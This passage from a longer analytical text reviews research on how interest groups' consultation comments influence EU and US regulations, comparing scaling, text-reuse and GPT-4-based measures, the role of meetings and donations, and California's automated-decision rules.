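On the first 15 laws, the Commission moved towards 52.4 per cent of *sectional* groups, which defend one part of society, such as farmers or chemical companies, and 50.0 per cent of *cause* groups, which defend a principle, such as environmental protection. The difference was not statistically significant. Sectional groups made up 73.4 per cent of the winners, but only because many more of them had taken part.

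In *Die Macht der Informationen*, Klüver (2012) extended the analysis to 2,696 interest groups and 56 initiatives and found that success depended on how much information a whole lobbying coalition supplied, rather than any single group. According to LSE's *Book Review* (2013), Klüver's 2013 book added two more resources, a coalition's citizen support and its economic power. Dür and colleagues list the book among the studies in which group type did not matter.

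The way Klüver's first measure works makes this less surprising. If the Commission moves towards stricter rules, every group that wanted stricter rules than the consultation paper proposed counts as a winner, whether it is a multinational or a small charity. One type of group can only do better than another by being on the winning side more often. *Affluence, congruence and lobbying success in EU climate policy* notes that business and public interest groups often lobby for the same cause, and that businesses often lobby against each other. Where that happens, sorting groups by type will not separate winners from losers.

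### The dispute over text scaling

In *Determinants of EU Interest Groups' Policy Preference Attainment*, Adriana Bunea, a political scientist who studies EU environmental policy, broke groups' consultation responses on five environmental laws down into specific demands and calculated a score for each group. In *Evaluating pluralism* (2014), she reports that business organisations had significantly higher preference attainment in the Commission's environmental consultations. This result does not fit easily with Dür and colleagues' explanation, since environmental law is where they would expect business to be on the defensive.

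In *To Wordfish or Not?*, Bunea also doubts that Wordfish suits this kind of document, objecting that researchers have to discard important content and whole observations to use it, and that they artificially lengthen some documents to meet the software's requirements. For the first 15 laws, for example, Klüver excluded 145 submissions because they were not in English and 7 because they had fewer than 100 words. The 15 per cent rule also removes vocabulary that only a few groups use. If ten out of a hundred commenters on an AI rule discussed outside evaluation of models, the analysis would omit the words specific to that subject.

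*Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups* (Bunea and Ibenskas, 2015) compared two ways of estimating groups' positions in one consultation, about carbon dioxide emissions from cars. Estimates from word frequencies showed relatively limited agreement with those from qualitative content analysis, and the choice of method changed the findings about how successful the groups had been.

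*The promises of quantitative text analysis in interest group research* (Klüver 2015) answered each objection and concluded that none prevents researchers from using the technique successfully. It also pointed out that the original project was the largest of its kind at the time. The conference paper had already argued that hand coding is laborious and unreliable, and cited an earlier comparison in which Wordfish estimates correlated highly with hand-coded ones.

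Klüver is right that hand coding is not a perfect standard, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the program is wrong. But word counts can reflect a group's subject rather than its position, and more data won't fix that. If a carmaker writes about engines and a charity writes about the climate, the program may place them far apart even if they want the same limit. Some of the apparent movement between the Commission's two texts may also be a change of style, because the Commission asks questions in a consultation paper but writes a preamble as law.

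If the critics are right, Klüver's finding of no difference is less informative, because random errors in the positions would spread wins and losses evenly across all types of group. One would expect a split of 50.0 to 52.4 per cent either from such errors or from groups that really were equally successful. Bunea and Ibenskas (2016), in *Estimating Interest Groups’ Policy Positions through Content Analysis*, argue that the choice of method should depend on the topic, the research question and the documents. For a narrow question about an AI rule, such as the deadline for reporting an incident, this advice seems to favour reading the submissions.

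### Why the results disagree

Different reference points can explain much of the difference between Dür and colleagues' findings and Bunea's. Suppose that, on a scale where higher numbers mean stricter rules, existing law is at 0, the Commission's consultation paper at 95, its proposal at 80 and the final law at 60. Business, which wants 20, gains ground in both rounds, but the final law is still further from its position than existing law was. Bunea, who studied the stage at which the Commission formulates policy, would record a success for business, while Dür and colleagues, who compare the final law with existing law, would record a defeat.

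In a rough recount of Dür and colleagues' data, changing the baseline reverses which side appears more successful. Across their issues, the median reversion point was 0, the median business position 27, the median outcome 50 and the median Commission position 70, while citizen groups wanted stricter regulation than the Commission. Going by these medians, the outcome was 4 points closer to business's position than the reversion point was, and 50 points closer to citizen groups' position. Compared with the Commission's position, the outcome was 20 points closer to business and 20 points further from citizen groups. The recount is rough because medians taken across many issues don't describe any real law.

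Adjusting for a group's distance from the Commission, as Dür and colleagues did, does not remove the problem. Suppose the reversion point is 0, the Commission is at 70, a business group is at 40 and a citizen group is at 100, so both groups are 30 points from the Commission. If the outcome is 50, the citizen group gains more measured from the reversion point (50 points against 30), but measured from the Commission's position it loses 20 while the business group gains 20. Dür and colleagues got much the same results with a second formula, which gives extra credit for ending up close to the outcome, but that formula also starts from the reversion point. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) similarly finds that assessments of success differ according to whether they take a reversion point into account, but that how they do so makes little difference.

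There is still a good case for their choice. They wanted to measure success over the whole legislative process, and little or no change was a realistic prospect, since the outcome was within ten points of the reversion point on 27 per cent of the issues. They concede that business may have won its most important battles before the Commission published anything, but they note that business often flatly opposed the proposals in their sample, which would be odd if it had shaped them.

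Klüver and Bunea both studied the stage before the formal proposal, so the reference point cannot explain why they disagree. The definition of an issue probably matters more. Wordfish places each group at one point on a single scale for a whole law, while Bunea counted separate demands. A company that loses on whether to have an emissions limit, but wins eight of its ten requests about how to test for it, would look unsuccessful on the scale but successful in the count. The comparison of methods on car emissions supports this explanation, since it used the same documents for each method and still produced different findings about success.

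The choice of sample also affects the results, though it seems more likely to change the size of a gap between groups than its direction. Dür and colleagues mostly chose proposals that newspapers had covered and asked about points of disagreement, and business does worst when there is conflict. Klüver needed published submissions in English, and Bunea studied a single policy area. The studies also categorise groups differently. Klüver's sectional groups include more than business, whereas Dür and colleagues put trade unions and professional associations in a separate category. Dür also warns that a group whose position the public already supports may look more influential than it is, which could overstate the influence of citizen groups on well-publicised laws.

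Dür and colleagues reason that the Commission's proposals usually pass, so groups defending existing law tend to lose. Before the AI Act, a developer that wanted no special duties for its models was defending existing law. Now the Act is existing law, and campaign groups that want to keep it are defending it when the Commission proposes to loosen it. The same reasoning that explains why business lost in 2008–2010 therefore suggests that business should usually do better than these groups on such proposals.

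## Text reuse as a trace of influence

Researchers disagree about which groups get their way in Brussels, largely because they differ in how they place groups on a scale. Text reuse analysis looks for wording that a letter shares with the final rule, so it doesn't need a scale. A computer can search thousands of letters, and anyone who doubts a match can read the two passages side by side. But letters and rules on the same subject share many words even when the letter had no influence.

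### How the comparison works

Logeart used this procedure to compare comments with draft EU regulations:

1. Strip the draft and the adopted regulation down to the binding text. Explanatory memoranda, signatures, footnotes and standard closing formulas go. Annexes stay, because they contain key definitions, thresholds and exemptions.
2. Translate all comments and their attachments into English.
3. Put every text in lower case, remove punctuation and very common words such as "the" and "between", and cut the other words to their stems.
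4. Cut each text into overlapping sequences of five words. A text of twelve words gives eight sequences.
5. Compare the two versions of the regulation and keep only the sequences that officials added, deleted or altered.
6. Search each comment for those sequences. A single shared sequence makes the comment a success.

Searching only the changed passages is essential because commenters constantly quote the draft they are discussing. A search of the full text would match almost every comment.

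Suppose a draft rule for AI developers reads "Providers shall report serious incidents within five days." The adopted rule reads "Providers shall report serious incidents within fifteen days of establishing a causal link between the model and the incident." After the common words and endings have gone, the adopted sentence is "provid report serious incid within fifteen day establish causal link model incid". It gives eight sequences, of which seven are new, and two of the draft's three sequences have disappeared. Three organisations had written in:

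| Sender | Letter | Changed sequence it contains | Program's verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | "The period should start on establishing a causal link between the model and the incident." | establish causal link model incid | Success | Officials copied its wording |
| Campaign group | "Please keep the duty to report serious incidents within five days." | report serious incid within five | Success | It lost |
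| Start-up | "Two weeks is realistic, and only once we know our system caused the harm." | None | Failure | It got almost exactly what it wanted |

Text matching counts the campaign group as influential because the group quoted words that officials then deleted. A researcher could ignore deleted sequences, but would then miss every successful request to delete text. The start-up isn't counted as influential because it described the change in its own words.

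Stock phrases also produce false matches. EU product law often uses expressions such as "placed on the market or put into service in the Union", which is reduced to exactly five stems. If officials add a clause containing that phrase, every comment that happens to use it counts as a success.

### Longer matches and looser ones

Requiring longer matches can reduce accidental ones. Logeart chose five words to give some context without being too long. Pagliari and Young (2020), in *Exploring Information Exchange among Interest Groups*, set a much longer minimum. They were looking for wording shared between lobby groups in EU consultations, and they wanted to be fairly sure that a match meant the groups had been in contact, directly or through a third party.

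They used local alignment, which tolerates small differences. The algorithm, Smith-Waterman, comes from molecular biology, where researchers use it to find similar stretches of genetic material. It adds 3 points for each matching word, subtracts 2 for a mismatch and 3 for a gap, and finds the stretch with the highest total. For example, two letters from Austrian business associations contain matching sentences, one beginning "The Austrian insurance industry welcomes" and the other "The industry welcomes". A search for identical sequences stops at the two extra words, whereas alignment subtracts 6 points and continues.

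Pagliari and Young counted two comments as linked only if at least ten sentences scored 45 or more, which is the score for fifteen matching words in a row. This threshold just excludes a sentence containing "a number of suggestions on how to improve the text further", which scored 42. They also removed sentences that shared ten or more consecutive words with the Commission's own documents. As a check, they ran their program on comments from different consultations, where nobody would expect coordination. It found 0.03 per cent as many matches as within consultations, and these came from groups reusing their own text.

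A high threshold also removes genuine borrowing. The number of links fell from 37,566 with the loosest filter to 11,325 with the strictest. One finding depended on the choice of filter. With a strict filter, business groups were significantly less likely than others to share text, but with a looser one the difference was no longer significant.

No threshold for shared wording can separate texts that share an idea from texts that only share a subject. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) compares local alignment with a trained language model on sections of American health care bills. Human coders had sorted those sections into categories that included a clear match of policy ideas, the same topic with a different idea, and boilerplate. A researcher studying influence wants only the clear matches, but two sections in any of these categories can share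 a lot of wording.

### Asking a language model instead

Logeart therefore added a second measure, using OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The model compared each article of the draft with the adopted version and listed the changes that mattered for policy. It then listed the requests in each comment, compared the two lists and classified the sender's requests as entirely, partially or not successful. A comment counted as a success if officials had granted at least one request.

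This should catch the start-up's letter in the example and reject the campaign group's. But a reader can't check a model's judgement as easily as a shared sentence. Under its instructions, the model must also judge whether the requests "successfully led to changes", which can't be determined from two lists.

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used language models to link comments to individual provisions in the rules of 44 US federal agencies. Where an agency modified a provision, it took wording directly from 10.8 per cent of the linked comments and addressed the substance of another 11.8 per cent in its own words. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26 and 32 per cent. By these labels, a search for shared wording would miss slightly more than half of the cases in which an agency seems to have acted on a comment. In a blind manual check of 70 cases, however, Spangher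 and colleagues confirmed only 80 per cent of the model's labels of direct borrowing.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, ran blind checks of this kind on rules of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Their language model agreed well with human readers on whether a comment addressed a particular obligation, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A separate program that scored the similarity of the proposed and final wording could not reliably distinguish minor edits from changes to what a company had to do. Measures of text reuse have the same weakness, because they count a copied correction to a cross-reference as much as a copied exemption.

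Fan and Yao cite work by Baumann and colleagues showing that an analysis that relies on a language model can reach the wrong conclusion because of the choice of model and prompt. Logeart read a random sample of the comments that GPT-4 had classified as successful, to see what kinds of change they had achieved, but reports no blind comparison with human coders. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) suggest a partial remedy in *Traceable by Design*. Their program for analysing EU consultation responses attaches a verbatim quotation to everything it extracts. GPT-4's classifications would be much easier to check if it had to quote both the request and the clause that granted it.

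Researchers can also look for similar views instead of comparing drafts. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) matched lobby groups' position papers by meaning with the speeches and amendments of members of the European Parliament. They had no list of proven links, so they tested their results against retweets and published meetings. Their best method scored 0.77, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They say a match means that two parties probably hold similar views, which may or may not be the result of influence.

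### What Logeart found

Logeart collected 129,153 comments on 482 Commission acts, and 8,319 of those comments came from identifiable organisations. Of the organisations' comments, 29 per cent succeeded when measured by text reuse and 13 per cent when assessed with GPT-4. Logeart scored citizens' comments by text reuse alone, and 0.06 per cent of them succeeded.

| Sender | Comments | Success by text reuse | Success by GPT-4 | Had met the Commission |
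|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business associations | 2,580 | 35.4% | 15.0% | 46.4% |
| Companies | 2,835 | 27.9% | 12.2% | 27.2% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 1,141 | 24.4% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Environmental organisations | 160 | 23.8% | 20.6% | 25.6% |
| Public authorities | 452 | 33.9% | 15.5% | 2.4% |
| Academic institutions | 251 | 26.3% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| All organisations | 8,319 | 29.0% | 13.1% | 32.3% |

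Many of the successes that Logeart read were exemptions for the sender's own sector, especially when the sender was a company. Others were delays, some of which gave firms up to ten more years to comply with an environmental rule. One of the text-reuse successes came from CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, which had used bold type for its proposed edits to a regulation on lighting products. Another came from a citizen who wrote in Spanish about endocrine disruptors (chemicals that interfere with hormones) and proposed no edits.

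Comments don't seem to shape much of the final text, despite a success rate of 29 per cent. On average, officials changed about 11 per cent of a draft's binding text, and they left 62 of the acts untouched. Of the text they did change, Logeart could trace only about 11 per cent to a specific comment. Fan and Yao similarly found that most revisions in the United States were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. Paraphrased suggestions may account for some of the untraced changes, and officials' own corrections probably account for many more.

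Logeart treats the published draft, which has already passed internal approval, as the text the Commission would have adopted without the comments. This is a better baseline than most researchers have, but a commenter still gets credit for a change that a member state or a private lobbyist also demanded.

Few of the acts have much to do with AI, and only three came from DG Connect, the department responsible for digital policy. In those three, about 31 per cent of the changed text matched a comment, nearly three times the average, but the sample is too small to support a conclusion about technology regulation.

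### Where the two measures disagree

The gap between 29 and 13 per cent means that at least 16 in every 100 comments share changed wording with the regulation even though GPT-4 found no granted request in them. The number is higher if some of the comments that GPT-4 counted as successful share no such wording. The two measures also differ on who succeeds.

Logeart reports these differences in *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When success is measured by text reuse, doubling the length of a comment multiplies its odds of success by about 2.3. When it is measured with GPT-4, the odds rise by a factor of less than 1.2. Most of this difference is probably mechanical. A long letter contains more five-word sequences, so it has more chances of matching something by accident, and it is more likely to quote a passage that officials later change. Long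 comments may well be better researched, but if that were the main reason for their success, it should have shown up in the GPT-4 results too.

The effect of language also depends on whether success is measured by text reuse or by GPT-4. In one of Logeart's samples, comments written in English, French or German had 2.6 times the odds of success under text reuse but no advantage under GPT-4. A machine translation from Polish or Greek is less likely to reproduce a regulation's exact English wording, which would explain the difference. Officials may also find comments in English, French or German easier to read, but that should have helped under both measures.

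Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) also appear disadvantaged only when success is measured by text reuse. On that measure, their odds of success were about 30 per cent lower than those of companies, after adjustment for comment length and other characteristics. On the GPT-4 measure, there was no significant difference. Environmental organisations had lower odds than companies under text reuse and higher odds under GPT-4, though each of these differences was statistically significant in only one of Logeart's two samples.

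The best explanation is probably that the groups write differently. A trade association's lawyers send replacement clauses, while a campaign group explains what is wrong and what should happen instead. If officials agree with the campaign group, they have to draft the clause themselves, and the program finds no reused text. GPT-4 may also make enough random mistakes to hide a real disadvantage, but such mistakes would shrink the gap between companies and environmental organisations and would not easily reverse it.

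The choice of measure matters for the claim that business should find technical acts easier to shape than legislation. Business associations and companies both do better than NGOs on these acts when influence is measured by text reuse, but when GPT-4 judges it, business associations are only 1.5 percentage points ahead of NGOs and companies are slightly behind them. Anyone who cites Logeart's figures as evidence of a business advantage should therefore name the measure.

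### Does meeting officials help?

Logeart's main question was whether comments do better when the sender has met the Commission. To answer it, Logeart combined the comments with records of more than 36,000 meetings that commissioners, their personal staff (cabinets) and the Directors-General who run the departments held between 2014 and 2023. The records leave out conversations with the more junior officials who do much of the drafting, so an organisation that deals mainly with those officials counts as having no access.

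Written comments also came from organisations that had many meetings. Organisations that both commented and had meetings made up 14 per cent of all those with meetings. They averaged 20 meetings each, compared with about 6 for all organisations with meetings. Google, Airbus, BusinessEurope and the European consumer organisation BEUC each had more than 250.

A simple comparison of success rates would be unfair, since organisations with access also tend to send longer and more complex comments. Logeart therefore used a statistical model to estimate the probability that each sender had access, based on the characteristics of the sender and the comment. Logeart then paired comments from organisations with access with comments from organisations that had nearly the same estimated probability but no access, and dropped those without a close match, which left 3,802 comments. An alternative method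 kept far more comments by giving extra weight to the most comparable ones, but the match was less even. Both methods compared comments on the same regulation.

Comments from organisations with access had 25 to 29 per cent higher odds of success when success was measured by text reuse, and 22 to 29 per cent higher odds when it was measured with GPT-4. The lowest of these four estimates, 22 per cent, is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

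The paper sometimes describes these comments as 22 to 29 per cent "more likely" to succeed, which makes the effect sound larger than it is. Suppose a comment without access has a 29 per cent chance of success:

odds without access = 0.29 / 0.71 = 0.408

odds with access = 0.408 × 1.29 = 0.527

chance with access = 0.527 / 1.527 = 34.5 per cent

The chance of success rises by 5.5 percentage points, or about one extra success for every eighteen comments. The same increase in odds raises GPT-4's lower starting point of 13 per cent to about 16 per cent. These differences are modest, but a single extra exemption can be worth a great deal to the company that gets it.

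On the GPT-4 measure, organisations with one to three meetings did no better than those with none, while those with nine or more had about 50 per cent higher odds. The odds also varied with the official's rank. Access to the Commission's President, Vice-Presidents or foreign policy chief was associated with 63 per cent higher odds, access to a Director-General with 52 per cent, and access to cabinet members with 26 per cent.

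None of this proves that meetings cause success. Matching balances only what researchers can observe, such as the length of a comment. An organisation with excellent engineers might get more meetings and win more amendments, even if the meetings made no difference. If meetings do help, it could be because the organisation passes on useful information or learns how the institution works, or because officials favour people they know.

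Logeart tried to separate these explanations using the change of Commission in December 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen succeeded Jean-Claude Juncker as President. If personal connections explain the benefit, only old meetings with people who stayed should be useful, but if an organisation's quality or its knowledge of the institution explains it, meetings with people who left should be useful too.

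The results fit the second prediction. Among 4,414 comments made under von der Leyen, past meetings with people who had stayed were associated with about 60 per cent higher odds of success. Past meetings with people who had left showed no clear association with success. Logeart also looked at meetings held after the Commission had adopted the regulation, as a sign of an organisation's general quality. These meetings could not have affected the regulation, and they too showed no clear association with success.

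This test is not conclusive. Meetings with the current Commission, whether around the time of the comment or earlier, showed no clear association with success either, although a personal connection to a serving official should help there too. Some of the 60 per cent may also reflect the rank of the officials who stayed. Directors-General are career civil servants, so they probably survive a change of Commission more often than politicians do, and Logeart had already found that access to them was especially valuable. The test also relies entirely on GPT-4's judgement of success.

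In the 2024 paper, Logeart called this evidence "suggestive". The abstract of a later version (Logeart, 2025) reports a further comparison, of the same organisation at times when it had more or fewer active connections, from which Logeart concludes more firmly that political connections are the key driver. This comparison is an improvement because it controls for anything about the organisation that stays constant. It doesn't control for things that change at the same time as the organisation's connections, such as a new lobbying team.

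### When commenters share their words

Organisations sometimes share text in their comments, which the comparison so far has not taken into account. In Pagliari and Young's sample of 4,222 comments on EU initiatives between 2016 and 2019, 10 per cent shared substantial wording with another organisation's comment on the same initiative. Organisations mostly shared text in small, temporary groups. An organisation that shared text did so with three others on average, while one that co-signed a letter had about ten co-signatories. Only 7 per cent of the pairs that shared text did so again on another issue, compared with 38 per cent of the pairs that co-signed.

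Groups that belonged to more associations were more likely to share text, which suggests that associations pass drafts among their members. But the method can't show who wrote a passage first, and this also applies to the identical wording in Google's and Microsoft's papers on the EU code for general-purpose AI models. If such a passage ends up in a rule, a text-reuse program counts it as a success for every organisation that sent it, including any that only copied it.

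If a company and a charity make the same argument, a regulator may reasonably give it more weight than if only the company had made it, provided the two are independent. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the company has given the charity money. It combines comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with data on donations by foundations linked to large companies.

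A given company and a given non-profit rarely comment on the same rule. Across all possible pairs in the data, it happened in 0.175 per cent of years. The likelihood was 76 per cent higher than usual for that pair in the year the company donated to the non-profit and the year after. In the strictest version of the analysis, donations made after the comments showed no such association, which makes it less likely that long-standing shared interests alone explain the pattern.

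Non-profits' comments also became more similar to their donors' comments after a recent donation. The similarity was about 6 per cent of a standard deviation higher than usual for that pair, which is a small and only marginally significant increase. Bertrand and colleagues also looked for signs that the non-profits were using the same vocabulary to argue the opposite case, and found none.

When a company and its recent grantee both commented on a rule, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment, by 16 per cent of a standard deviation, than to comments on that rule from companies without such a grantee. Agencies that routinely name commenters also named the company about a third more often.

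These similarity scores come from latent semantic analysis, which summarises the mix of words in a document and ignores their order. Two texts can therefore score as similar without sharing a phrase, so the scores do not measure text reuse. Bertrand and colleagues also compared comments with the agency's discussion rather than with the binding rule, because an agency may change a rule by altering one word, and legal drafting is written very differently from a comment letter. However, an agency can discuss a company's argument at length before rejecting it. The researchers accept that the score shows, at a minimum, that the company had the regulator's attention.

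They offer two interpretations of their results. Non-profits may be selling their comments, or companies may be paying for the work of non-profits that already agree with them. The second is more innocent, but officials who don't know about the money would still overestimate how much independent support the company has. Companies may also be supporting their case in other ways at the same time. Adjusting for spending on lobbyists didn't change the results, but the spending data only show which agency a company lobbied, not which rule. Logeart also objects that the study doesn't control for how close a company already was to the agency's initial position.

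Some individual cases are much clearer than the averages. Bertrand and colleagues recount a *New York Times* report that the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014, the branch sent the state's utility regulator comments that supported the company's position and were copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. The regulator cited those comments when it cut its energy-efficiency goals by 90 per cent. A program that compared only the public comments with the decision would have attributed any shared wording to the NAACP.

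## What regulators in the United States and China changed after comments

Researchers in the United States were comparing draft rules with final ones long before anyone regulated AI. Most of the rules they studied concern pollution, transport or finance, and federal agencies have finished too few AI rules to show whether the patterns they found also hold for AI. But California's privacy agency and China's internet regulator have each published a draft and a final text on AI, and both cut a good deal from their drafts.

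### Whether business gets more of what it asks for

Marissa Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) examined eight federal rules and found little business influence. According to *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), the agencies Golden studied generally resisted major changes, and the changes they did make tended to favour the proposal's supporters over its critics.

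Part of the reason is probably legal. A substantial change can force an agency to open a new comment period, so agencies try to publish nearly finished proposals, which leaves less for commenters to change.

Eight rules are too few for much statistical comparison. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Wagner and colleagues put the number of rules in that study at forty and describe them as lower-profile rules from four federal agencies. Businesses sent 57 per cent of the comments and non-governmental organisations sent 22 per cent.

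*The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) describes how a related study of 40 rules measured influence. Human coders read every comment and the draft and final rules. They recorded which way each rule had moved overall and whether the agency had made the main changes each commenter requested. For example, if most commenters on a lorry-safety rule wanted less regulation and the final rule was laxer than the draft, the overall change would match what most commenters wanted.

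Yackee and Yackee found that business commenters had an important influence on final rules and that other commenters did not. Business also had more influence when it made up a larger share of the commenters. This could mean that officials favour business, or that they give way when nearly everyone who writes to them agrees. These explanations are hard to separate on a low-profile rule, because the companies that have to pay for the rule may be the only ones who read it.

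Some changes between a draft and a final rule come from the later review by the president's Office of Management and Budget, not from the comments. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, found that lobbying during this review was associated with changes to the rule. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Their later work, which Yackee summarises, found that among rules that attracted lobbying at this stage between 2005 and 2011, an average of 18 per cent of a rule's content changed during the review.

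Wagner and colleagues studied a complete set of Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution from industry. Industry sent about 81 per cent of the comments and public interest groups sent 4 per cent. The changes the agency then made to the rules favoured industry by four to one.

That ratio is difficult to interpret. Industry sent about twenty times as many comments as public interest groups, so public interest groups did better per comment. But industry had already had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency per rule before the proposal came out, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups, so it may have won a lot by then. Wagner and colleagues also consider whether the EPA publishes especially strict proposals because it expects industry pressure. If so, officials had planned some of the concessions to industry from the start.

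There is fairly good evidence that businesses have an advantage, but it falls well short of showing that they have captured the agencies. Yackee studied 36 transport rules and found that businesses often took part and seemed to influence some rules without dominating them. State and local officials also commented, which may have kept the agencies from relying on industry for information. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar, whose research the Niskanen Center discussed in an interview, finds that agencies do change rules in response to interest groups, especially coalitions of different kinds of organisation. A company that wants a change may therefore do better to recruit other kinds of organisation than to recruit more companies.

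### Replies that change nothing

American agencies have to respond to comments, so their final rules include long discussions of which commenters said what. Researchers have often used these discussions as a sign of influence, because counting the comments an agency cites is much easier than tracing changes in the law.

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that roughly two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, the binding text had not changed. Tran and colleagues, who summarise the study, add that agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Counting citations could therefore make large companies seem influential when agencies had rejected their comments at length.

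Some of the two-thirds of cited commenters who saw no change in the text presumably got what they wanted, because they had asked the agency to keep the proposal as it was.

The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* reports a similar gap between how agencies replied to comments and what they changed in rules with a large economic impact. Agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, but significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy. Agencies replied in much more detail to comments on a rule's legal foundation than to other comments, but rarely changed the policy in response. This fits Love's view that agencies write their replies partly for the judges who may later review the rule.

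*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examines comments from members of Congress to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, between 2010 and 2022. The commission was no more likely to cite committee chairs or members of the majority party than other members, but it responded more to better comments. Kinnard measured responses by citations in the final rule, so the results show whom the commission chose to answer, but not whether it changed anything in response.

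Fan and Yao avoided the problem by ignoring citations and splitting EPA rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to monitor emissions. They matched comments to 12,243 obligations in 29 proposed rules and checked what happened to each one. The EPA revised 69.0 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the others.

When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the association between comments and revision was smaller and could have been due to chance. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.83 to 2.87). A likely explanation is that some rules are controversial, which both attracts comments and makes officials rewrite them. For instance, a new administration that dislikes a rule may revise obligations that nobody mentioned.

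The agency also doesn't seem to have based its revisions on how many commenters supported or opposed an obligation. It revised 62.3 per cent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 per cent of those that at least one commenter supported, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some obligations had both supporters and opponents, which makes a difference harder to detect. Still, if officials had simply given way to opposition, they would probably have revised a larger share of the opposed obligations than of the supported ones.

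Fan and Yao divided commenters only into organisations and individuals, so their results don't settle whether business has an advantage. Organisations were the majority of commenters on 87 per cent of the heavily discussed obligations that the agency only reworded, but on 57 per cent of those it changed in substance. The pattern was inconclusive within individual rules, so it may reflect which rules organisations comment on rather than a tendency to win trivial edits. The labels are also uncertain, because Fan and Yao inferred them from the titles of comments, and the share of organisations in the data falls from 28.6 to 14.4 per cent under a stricter method.

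### Who supplies the evidence on AI

In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If AI companies supplied most of the evidence on their own industry, they might be able to steer regulators without private lobbying.

Tran and colleagues tested the first half of that worry on 2,664 comments from 40 federal files on AI. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, then classified the sources as research articles, legal sources, government documents or websites. For comments of equal length, civil society groups, universities, public bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

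Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Companies' lower citation rates do not necessarily mean that industry was unprepared. A company may send a short letter about its own products because it has already paid an association to write one that cites more sources.

Tran and colleagues also found that 55.8 per cent of 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. The top 5 per cent, or 38 commenters, made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8 per cent). They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. A regulator worried about the same commenters repeatedly citing themselves should therefore look at particular organisations, not only at industry.

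Companies may still cite themselves more than these figures show. Tran and colleagues identified self-citations from information about authors' affiliations, which is more complete for research articles than for websites, so they may have missed cases such as a developer citing its own blog. When businesses cited their own research, 64.1 per cent of the citations were to preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities. Preprints are normal in AI research, though, and made up 41.9 per cent of all research citations in the comments.

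All of this measures the evidence supplied, not its effect. Many of the files have led to no regulation, so there is often no final rule to check.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California has finished its rule on automated decision-making. The state's privacy law, which voters amended in 2020, requires the California Privacy Protection Agency to write rules on people's rights to opt out of automated decision-making and to get information about it. The law doesn't define the term, so the agency had to decide how broadly to define it.

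In November 2024 the agency's board voted four to one to open draft rules on automated decisions for comment, in a package that also covered risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The first comment period ended on 19 February 2025. On 1 May the board approved a much narrower version for a second comment period, and in July it adopted the rules without restoring what it had cut. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions.

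Those duties are to tell people before using the technology on them, to let them opt out in many cases, and to explain on request how it was used. The agency kept most of these requirements but made them apply in fewer situations.

| Subject | Draft of November 2024 | Final rules of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Tools that make a decision, replace a human decision-maker or provide a key factor in a human's decision | Only tools that make a decision without human involvement, as the rules define it |
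| Types of decision | Finance, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, work, health care, and essential goods and services | No longer insurance, criminal justice, or essential goods and services |
| Profiling | Duties also applied to extensive profiling of workers, students and people in public places, and to profiling for behavioural advertising | These no longer trigger the duties by themselves |
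| Training | Duties also applied to the use of personal data to train certain systems | No longer triggers the duties, though some training still requires a risk assessment |
| Artificial intelligence | Defined and regulated by name | Term deleted |

The new definition of the technology probably matters most. If a landlord used software to score applicants for a flat and an employee then picked the tenant, the draft would have given the landlord duties to the applicants when the score was a key factor in the choice. Under the final rules, the landlord has no such duties if the employee knows how to interpret the score, considers it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to decide differently. Agency staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year costs for this part of the package from $834 million to $143 million, and that about 90 per cent of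 the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply.

Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had asked for most of these cuts. They argued that the draft would cover ordinary software and cost too much, and that the agency had no authority to regulate much of what the draft covered, such as a company's advertising to its own customers. Unions and privacy groups wanted the agency to keep or strengthen the broader draft, and they got some of what they wanted. A business that systematically observes its workers or job applicants and uses software to infer their ability or performance must still carry out a risk assessment.

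Business did very well compared with the draft, though it still ended up with more regulation than under the earlier law, which had no detailed duties of this kind. The draft is the better baseline for judging the comments' effect, because by then the agency was legally required to produce some rules and was unlikely to abandon them.

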